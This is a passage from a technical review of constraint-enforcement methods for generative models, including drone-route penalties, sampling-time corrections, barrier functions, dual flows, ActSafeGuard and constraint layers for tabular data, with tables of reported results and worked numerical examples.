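| No-fly | 0.1 | 0.76 | 1.43 |
| No-fly and acceleration | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.93 |

The no-fly penalty worked on its own, but adding the acceleration term brought violations back to about their original level. Aghazadeh and colleagues explain that staying out of the disc requires a sharp detour at its edge, and the acceleration term smooths out that detour. They suggest raising the no-fly weight along with the acceleration weight.

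The data loss also opposes the penalty in this test, because Aghazadeh and colleagues did not remove the demand inside the disc. Integrating the two Gaussian modes over the disc shows that it contains about 1.1 per cent of the demand, so a model that matched the demand perfectly would break the rule more often than the unpenalised network did.

### Several no-fly zones and an energy penalty

In the Milan experiment, the demand comes from mobile-phone activity, and the energy penalty is based on a model of the power a rotary-wing drone needs. The table gives averages over the three training runs.

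| Penalties | Coverage, one disc | Coverage, four discs | Inside zones, one disc (%) | Inside zones, four discs (%) | Power, one disc (W) | Power, four discs (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.839 | 0.908 | 2.27 | 1.56 | 2,120 | 2,380 |
| No-fly | 0.865 | 0.911 | 0.011 | 0.189 | 2,230 | 2,240 |
| Energy | 0.646 | 0.737 | 5.98 | 13.2 | 510 | 514 |
| Acceleration | 0.410 | 0.430 | 5.10 | 16.4 | 1,020 | 1,040 |
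| No-fly and energy | 0.572 | 0.230 | 0.011 | 11.9 | 819 | 1,680 |
| All three | 0.104 | 0.188 | 0.102 | 0.032 | 645 | 457 |

With four discs, the no-fly penalty worked well alone, but adding the energy penalty made violations far more common than with no penalties at all. With both penalties, the violation rate had a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points across runs, so one unlucky run can't explain the result. The drone also entered the zones more often, 103 times per flight compared with 61 without penalties.

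With one disc, the same pair of penalties left only about three of the 25,600 sampled points on each route inside the zone. The share inside the zone, the number of entries and the time spent there all match the results for the no-fly penalty alone to the last printed digit, including their standard deviations. The match could be a coincidence, since the counts are so small, or a copying error. The maximum depth differs, at 0.023 with the energy penalty and 0.008 without it.

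A curved trade-off could in principle cause such a sudden failure. On the quarter circle, suppose an energy term adds μD to the loss, because routes that fit the data better also use less energy. The penalty weight at which the best model switches from accurate to valid then rises from 1 to 1 + μ. With λ = 1.5, adding an energy term with μ = 1 moves the best model from V = 0 to V = 1.

In Milan, however, training seems to have stopped at a poor solution rather than switched to a better one that ignores the zones. The combined version used an energy weight of 10⁻³, a tenth of the weight in the version with energy alone. If it had ignored the zones, its coverage should have been between the 0.737 of the energy version and the 0.908 of the version without penalties, but it was 0.230. It also used more power than the energy version, with no clear reduction in violations, though coverage and power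 are only indirect measures of the terms in the loss. One test would be to start from the network trained with the no-fly penalty and add the energy penalty gradually. If that reached a lower total loss, the optimisation would be to blame rather than the weights.

Adding the acceleration penalty reduced violations with four discs to 0.032 per cent, but the coverage score was only 0.188, so the routes avoided the zones but failed to cover the map well. Two competing flow-matching planners in the study never entered a zone, yet their coverage scores were slightly negative because the drone stayed in one corner of the map.

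The comparison between one disc and four has weaknesses beyond the different disc positions and the single-seed search for weights. The energy penalty alone caused more than twice as many violations with four discs as with one, so the no-fly penalty had a stronger effect to counteract. Aghazadeh and colleagues also list only one pair of weights for the combined penalties, 500 for no-fly and 10⁻³ for energy, which may suit one layout better than the other. The search scored each pair by its rank on violations, power and coverage, with violations counting most. Ranks ignore the size of a difference, so a rise in violations from 0.2 to 12 per cent can worsen a pair's score no more than a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

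The Milan results are consistent with additional regions making a penalty more likely to fail when another goal competes with it. They don't show that this failure requires several regions, since on the artificial map the acceleration term cancelled the penalty's benefit with only one disc.

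## Methods that do not rely on a training penalty

Penalising a distilled model's output and adjusting the multiplier during training both still rely on a training penalty. Other methods correct each sample during generation or build the valid set into the model. Correcting one sample does not change the others, so samples that share parameters can no longer keep each other in a forbidden region. Non-convexity still causes problems, but it mostly reduces fidelity rather than raising the violation rate.

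### Correcting samples during generation

Baheri's sampling-time correction changes the velocity that each sample follows through a trained model. Instead of v(x, t), the sample moves with velocity

v(x, t) − η(t)·∇ℓ(x)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the violation function. The strength η(t) is zero until t = 0.3 and then rises as η_max·((t − 0.3)/0.7)², with η_max between 0.5 and 1.5.

Inside a disc obstacle, the extra term points directly away from the centre and has length η(t). Outside the obstacles, it is zero. If the network moves a sample inwards at a speed of 0.4 while η(t) = 1, the sample's depth in the obstacle falls at a rate of 0.6. The sample behaves much like a single free sample, which can always reduce its distance to the valid set, except that the network's velocity also affects its motion.

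With the three obstacles, the correction reduced the penalised model's violation rate from 2.50 to 0.70 per cent, which is also below plain flow matching's 1.70 per cent. This reduction is about 4.5 standard errors, too large to attribute to random variation in the samples.

Some violations remain because the correction can push a sample only a limited distance. The total push, η(t) summed over the whole of generation, is about 0.23·η_max, or at most 0.35, while the central obstacle has a radius of 1.2. The network's own velocity can add to this push or work against it. The correction cut the number of violations by 72 per cent but their total depth by only half. Their average depth rose from 0.18 to 0.33, so the correction seems to have removed mainly the shallow ones, which fits this explanation.

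The correction made fidelity worse, raising the penalised model's MMD from 0.68×10⁻³ to 0.82×10⁻³, about twice the score of plain flow matching. Scores this small may differ by chance, but the way the correction works could also explain the increase. It pushes a sample out through the nearest side of an obstacle, whichever mode the sample was heading for, and it is strongest at the end of sampling, when little time is left to reach the data. On the half-plane and the ring, the correction improved the MMD to 0.29×10⁻³ and 0.51×10⁻³, respectively.

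Baheri proves a limit on how far the correction can shift a finished sample. However, the limit grows exponentially with the slope of the network's velocity, so it is loose for samples between modes, where that slope is large.

The obstacle experiment does not include the correction applied to a model trained without a penalty, an important comparison that Baheri reports only for the half-plane. In the half-plane experiment, the violation rate averaged over three training runs was 0.50 per cent for plain flow matching, 0.20 per cent with the penalty alone, 0.10 per cent with the correction alone and 0.02 per cent with both. The penalised model also needed a weaker correction to eliminate violations, with η_max = 0.5 instead of 2.0.

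These results don't show how much the penalty contributed to the 0.70 per cent on the obstacles. The correction might work better without the penalty, because the unpenalised model starts with fewer violations, or worse, because those violations are deeper on average (0.24 compared with 0.18). Running the correction on the existing unpenalised model would settle this without new training.

When the valid regions are separate, a strong enough correction of this kind can send samples to both and leave the gap between them completely empty, which a continuous generator cannot do. Suppose the stretch between 0 and 1 is forbidden and the violation function is the distance to the nearer edge. The correction pushes samples just left of 0.5 to the left and samples just right of it to the right, however close together they were, so the map from noise to samples has a jump. With η_max = 1.5, Baheri's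 schedule could empty only gaps up to about 0.7 wide, if the network's velocity neither helped nor hindered.

### Barrier functions and a choice between two regions

Baheri's correction has a fixed strength, so it may be too weak for some samples and stronger than necessary for others. Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, instead calculate the smallest sufficient correction at every step.

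A barrier function h(x) is positive inside the valid set, zero on its boundary and negative in forbidden regions. The starting noise usually breaks the rule, so Gadginmath and colleagues add an allowance ε that is at least as large as the initial violation and shrinks to zero by the end of generation. At each step of length Δt, they require

new (h + ε) ≥ (1 − αΔt) · old (h + ε)

where α is a positive constant and αΔt is at most 1. The sum h + ε starts at zero or above, and each step multiplies its lower limit by a number that isn't negative, so it can never become negative. At the end ε = 0, which means h ≥ 0 and the sample is valid. The proof works for a valid set of any shape. Random noise during generation doesn't invalidate it either, because the program draws the noise for each step before choosing the push.

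The program enforces this inequality only approximately, by replacing h with a straight-line approximation. This gives a simple formula for the smallest push but introduces an error where the boundary is curved. In a test on images, the largest error in a single step ranged from 5.8 to 22.7, depending on how quickly ε shrank at each stage. The finished images still obeyed the rule, as did all the other samples in the paper's main experiments, but the proof doesn't cover the approximate version.

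Gadginmath and colleagues also tested the method on a valid set with two separate regions. A model trained on pictures of bedrooms had to draw one of two specific windows, A or B, in a fixed part of the image. A blend of the two windows was invalid. The natural barrier function for "A or B" is the larger of the barrier functions for each window, h_A and h_B.

This maximum has a sharp crease where h_A = h_B. On one side its gradient points towards window A and on the other towards window B, so a sample near the crease can get pushes in alternating directions from one step to the next. To prevent this, Gadginmath and colleagues replace the maximum with the smooth function that Flinkow and colleagues use in their logic:

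(1/β)·log(e^(βh_A) + e^(βh_B))

The gradient of this smooth function is a weighted average of the two original gradients, and most of the weight goes to the closer window. For example, suppose the image is a single number, window A is centred on 0, window B is centred on 1, and the barrier functions are 0.005 − x² and 0.005 − (1 − x)². At x = 0.4 with β = 20, window A's gradient gets 98 per cent of the weight.

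The smooth function is always larger than the true maximum, by up to (log 2)/β. In the one-number example, any β below about 2.8 would make the smooth function positive at x = 0.5, so an equal blend of the windows would count as valid. A larger β, or subtracting (log 2)/β from the function, avoids this. The gradient is also zero at x = 0.5, but this is a problem only for a sample that lands exactly there.

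Over several random seeds, every image matched one of the windows to within the tolerance, and both windows appeared. The starting noise determined which one, usually within the first few steps. This shows that the method can choose between separate regions, but not that it chooses each region as often as the data would require, and nothing in the formula ensures this. The test was also limited to windows that looked natural in a bedroom. Gadginmath and colleagues expect image quality to suffer when a required patch is unlike anything the model would normally generate.

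The larger tests used convex rules. In one, a robot had to push a block without jerky movements. The ordinary model broke the smoothness limit 14 times per episode on average, while the corrected model never broke it in 100 episodes. The average task reward was 0.92 for both. In the other test, 500 images had to contain one particular window. Outside the window, the images were about 10 per cent less diverse than without the rule, which Gadginmath and colleagues attribute to the shared window.

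Gadginmath and colleagues prove a bound on how much the pushes change the distribution of samples, and a push adds less to this bound when the noise level is high. They therefore make most of the correction early, whereas Baheri makes none in the first 30 per cent of generation. Late correction still matters for exact validity. In a test with one random seed, switching off the correction for the last 5 per cent of generation made no visible difference, but switching it off for the last 60 per cent left the window badly distorted.

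### Multipliers for individual samples

*Constrained Flow Matching via Lagrangian Dual Flows* adds a multiplier to each sample's correction. Let q(x) be positive when the sample breaks a rule. A squared penalty during sampling gives the velocity

v − c·q·∇q

where c is a fixed strength. This push fades as the sample approaches the boundary. If the network moves the sample inwards at speed 1, c = 20 and ∇q has length 1, the two balance at q = 0.05, so the sample stays slightly inside the forbidden region. Increasing c reduces the violation, but it also forces the program to take smaller steps.

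The dual flow replaces c·q with λ + c·q. While the sample breaks the rule, λ grows at the rate

q/(1−t)²

so even a small remaining violation eventually builds up enough push to overcome the network's velocity. The growth speeds up near t = 1, because generation has to end there.

In the main non-convex test, the model generates paths for a robot among randomly placed circular obstacles. A penalty applied during training couldn't account for these obstacles, because they aren't known until generation. The table gives the average time and violation per path over 20 paths. The last row shows the results after adding two quick steps that move the finished path onto the valid set.

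| Method | Time, two obstacles (ms) | Violation, two obstacles | Time, six obstacles (ms) | Violation, six obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty during sampling | 48.4 | 0.0010 | 46.6 | 0.0059 |
| Barrier method | 2,365 | 0 | 3,909 | 0 |
| Dual flow | 45.2 | 0.000073 | 46.2 | 0.00020 |
| Dual flow with final projection | 46.8 | less than 0.000001 | 48.6 | 0.000016 |

With six obstacles, the dual flow with projection was about 80 times faster than an earlier barrier method than the one Gadginmath and colleagues propose. The earlier method solves an optimisation problem at each step, and at some steps no push satisfied all the conditions, so the program had to relax them. The zeros for this method are too favourable because they leave out paths for which the calculation broke down, and according to the paper some of its paths did hit obstacles.

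The figures for the dual flow are average violation sizes, so they don't show how many paths touched an obstacle. Twenty paths would also be too few to measure a low collision rate, because even if none of them had a collision, the true rate could be as high as 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

The test also leaves out the hardest layouts, because the program rejects any in which obstacles overlap or come too close together. Overlapping obstacles can trap samples. The convergence proof also assumes that no rule's gradient is a combination of the others', and the opposing gradients of overlapping obstacles violate this assumption. The proof guarantees only that samples end up valid, so they may still not match the data.

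### Stopping at the boundary

The methods described so far let a sample pass through forbidden regions on its way to a valid endpoint. *ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sample in the valid set throughout by starting from a valid noise point and shortening any step that would cross a boundary.

Suppose the valid set is the region where a_i·x ≤ b_i for every wall i, and the network proposes a step d. The fraction of the step that fits before the first wall is

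α = the smallest value of (b_i − a_i·x)/(a_i·d)

taken over the walls that d points towards. The sample then moves by d if α is at least 1, and by α·d otherwise. For example, if a wall is at 1, the sample is at 0.7 and the proposed step is 0.5, then α = 0.6 and the sample stops exactly at the wall.

Ma and colleagues apply ActSafeGuard's rule during training as well as sampling. When a step ends at a wall, proposing a longer one in the same direction doesn't change the result, but turning the step moves its endpoint along the wall, so the network can learn to turn. The researchers tested this by blocking the part of the gradient that passes through the scaling factor. Success fell from 98 to 3 per cent on a task in which a robot had to put down a shoe, with limits on position and speed. On another task, with only position limits, it fell from 97 to 95 per cent.

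In simulations with two large robot models, every step taken with the method stayed within the limits, which define convex sets. Without the method, about half of one model's steps and 20 to 23 per cent of the other's stayed within the limits, although every training example was valid. Average task success with the method was between 1.25 percentage points lower and 6.25 points higher than without it.

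The only non-convex test used a real robot arm, which had to guide a ball along an L-shaped corridor. The arm succeeded in all five attempts with ActSafeGuard and in four without it. A difference of one attempt is no evidence of an improvement, but the test shows that the calculation works in a corridor with a bend. The method needs only the distance to the first wall along a straight line, which is easy to find even when the set isn't convex.

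A bend can still stop a sample in the wrong place. Suppose the corridor consists of a horizontal arm, where a is between 0 and 3 and b is between 0 and 1, and a vertical arm with the two ranges swapped. A sample at (2.5, 0.5) that heads for (0.5, 2.5) reaches the upper wall of the horizontal arm at (2, 1). If the network's velocity there still points up and to the left, α is zero and the sample doesn't move, even though sliding left along the wall would take it to the bend. It stays there until the velocity changes direction. The sample is valid but may be far from any data.

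Training has a related problem, which can arise only when the allowed set is not convex. The straight line from (2.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 2.5) leaves the corridor between (2, 1) and (1, 2), so some of the mixed training points are forbidden and the formula for α has no valid starting point.

Separate valid regions are harder still, because a sample can never leave the region where it started if each step stops at the first wall. The share of samples in each region then depends on the starting noise, regardless of what the network learns.

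### A layer for rules that contain "or"

A model can also guarantee validity by correcting its output in a final layer. *Beyond the Convexity Assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) describes such a layer for models that generate rows of a table. The layer accepts rules that combine linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", so the valid set can have holes or separate pieces. For example, one rule for house sales requires a price above $400,000 if the postcode is 98004 or 98005. This is an "or" rule because a row satisfies it by having either a different postcode or a high enough price.

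With one variable, the layer moves an invalid value to the nearest valid one. Suppose the valid values run from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4:

| Value from the network | Value after the layer |
|---|---|
| below 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | unchanged |
| between 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 up to 3 | 3 |
| 3 to 4 | unchanged |
| above 4 | 4 |

The output jumps from 1 to 3 at the midpoint of the gap. This jump avoids the limit on continuous generators, so the model can produce samples in both valid regions without producing any between them.

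The jump doesn't help the network learn which region to use. The layer's slope is 1 in the valid intervals and 0 in the gap, except at the midpoint, where it is undefined. Suppose the network outputs 1.4 and the rest of the loss would be lower at 3.5. The layer returns 1 and would still return 1 if the network's output rose slightly, so this sample provides no gradient towards the other region. If a boundary depends on another variable, some gradient can reach that variable. For example, if the upper end of the first interval is x_2, changing x_2 changes the layer's output.

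With several variables, the layer processes them in a fixed order. Before training, a program works out which values of the earlier variables leave at least one valid choice for the later ones. The layer can then correct each variable once without going back. The result is always valid but may not be the nearest valid point, because the order determines which variables change first. The number of rules the program derives can also grow very quickly with the number of variables.

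Stoian and Giunchiglia added the layer to five kinds of generator and tested each on five data sets. Without it, more than half of the samples broke at least one rule in 13 of the 25 cases. On the house sales data, every sample from every generator broke a rule. An earlier layer accepts only linear inequalities joined by "and", so it can describe only convex sets. On the house sales data, it left every sample from one generator invalid and reduced the violation rate for the other four to between 2.6 and 23.9 per cent. The new layer eliminated violations in all 25 cases.

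The researchers measured the usefulness of the generated data by training classifiers on it and testing them on real data. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. The new layer raised this score in 19 of 20 comparisons with unconstrained models. The largest gain was 21.4 percentage points, from 3.9 to 25.3 per cent. Its gains over the convex-only layer were smaller and less consistent, with a higher score in 13 of 20 cases. Most of the benefit over an unconstrained model therefore seems to come from enforcing the simpler, convex rules. Rejecting invalid samples lowered the score in 17 of 20 cases.

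### Coordinates in which every point is valid

Moving invalid values to the nearest boundary can make too many samples lie exactly on it. Upreti and Belle (2026), in *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary*, study this problem in the earlier, convex-only layer. Their examples include taxi journeys, in which the drop-off must come after the pick-up. If the layer moves an early drop-off to the pick-up time, the journey counts as valid but lasts no time.

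Upreti and Belle predict how serious the problem will be from a ratio R, the spread of the variables divided by the spread of the margin. If the standard deviation is 9 days for pick-up times and 10 minutes for journey lengths, R is about 1,300. A generator could then match the pick-up and drop-off times separately but get the small difference between them wrong. Perhaps 40 per cent of its drop-offs would come before the pick-up, and most of the other journeys would last for days. The layer would change the early drop-offs into journeys of zero length and leave the days-long journeys as they are.

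Their remedy is to let the network generate the margin itself. For a rule b > a, the network outputs two unrestricted numbers, z_1 and z_2, and the program calculates

a = z_1

b = a + log(1 + e^(z_2))

The generator can output z, the logarithm of a quantity that must be positive. The quantity is then e^z, which is always positive, so every output is valid. For a variable that must lie between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, the formula is l + (u − l)/(1 + e^(−z)). The discriminator also works with the z values, so a margin of a few minutes is no longer negligible next to a spread of several days.

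On four data sets of molecules, chemical reactions and taxi journeys, this method reproduced the margins much better than the clamping layer. Upreti and Belle measured the error by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and found it was up to 25 times smaller with the new coordinates. Both methods had 100 per cent validity. The layer for "or" rules also moves invalid values to a boundary, so it could distort margins in the same way.

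These smooth coordinates don't suit margins that often take exactly the same value, as whole-number margins do, because they spread the repeated values out. Upreti and Belle therefore also built a hybrid that uses the coordinates for a variable only if an unconstrained generator keeps it within its limits in fewer than 90 per cent of samples and no single margin value makes up more than 20 per cent of the data. Otherwise, the hybrid clamps the variable. It matched or outperformed the clamping layer on that layer's own benchmark.

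The more serious limit is that all the rules must be linear and joined by "and", which makes the valid set convex. The interior of such a set can be stretched smoothly to fill an entire space, so one set of coordinates covers it. A set with a hole doesn't allow this. For Baheri's ring, one could let the network generate an angle and a number z that sets the radius to

1.5 + 1.3/(1 + e^(−z))

Every output would then be valid, but angles that differ by a full turn would describe the same point. The three obstacles have no equally simple formula. With separate valid regions, the model would have to choose a region and then generate a point inside it. The network would still have to learn how often to choose each one.

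### What each method needs

All these methods need some description of the valid set, and most need it every time they generate a sample, whereas a training penalty needs it only during training.

| Method | What it needs | Extra work when generating |
|---|---|---|
| Baheri's correction | A violation function with a gradient | One gradient at most steps |
| Barrier functions | A smooth function that is positive on valid samples | 63 ms instead of 47 ms per sample in the robot test |
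| Dual flow | A formula with a gradient for each rule | About 6 per cent more time in a simple two-dimensional test |
| ActSafeGuard | A valid starting point and the distance to the first wall along a line | One distance calculation per step |
| Layer for "or" rules | Linear inequalities and the nearest valid value of each variable | 0.10–0.22 seconds per 1,000 samples, instead of 0.05–0.15 |
| Valid coordinates | A formula that turns any numbers into a valid sample | One evaluation of the formula |

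The need for a formula rules out many tasks in which people can recognise a bad output but cannot define it exactly. Gadginmath and colleagues tried using neural classifiers as barrier functions to keep inappropriate content out of images, but the classifiers sometimes gave unsafe images high scores, so the method did not correct them. They also tried a model that generates a compressed code and then decodes it into an image. The correction changed the right part of the picture, but the required window came out blurred and in the wrong colours.
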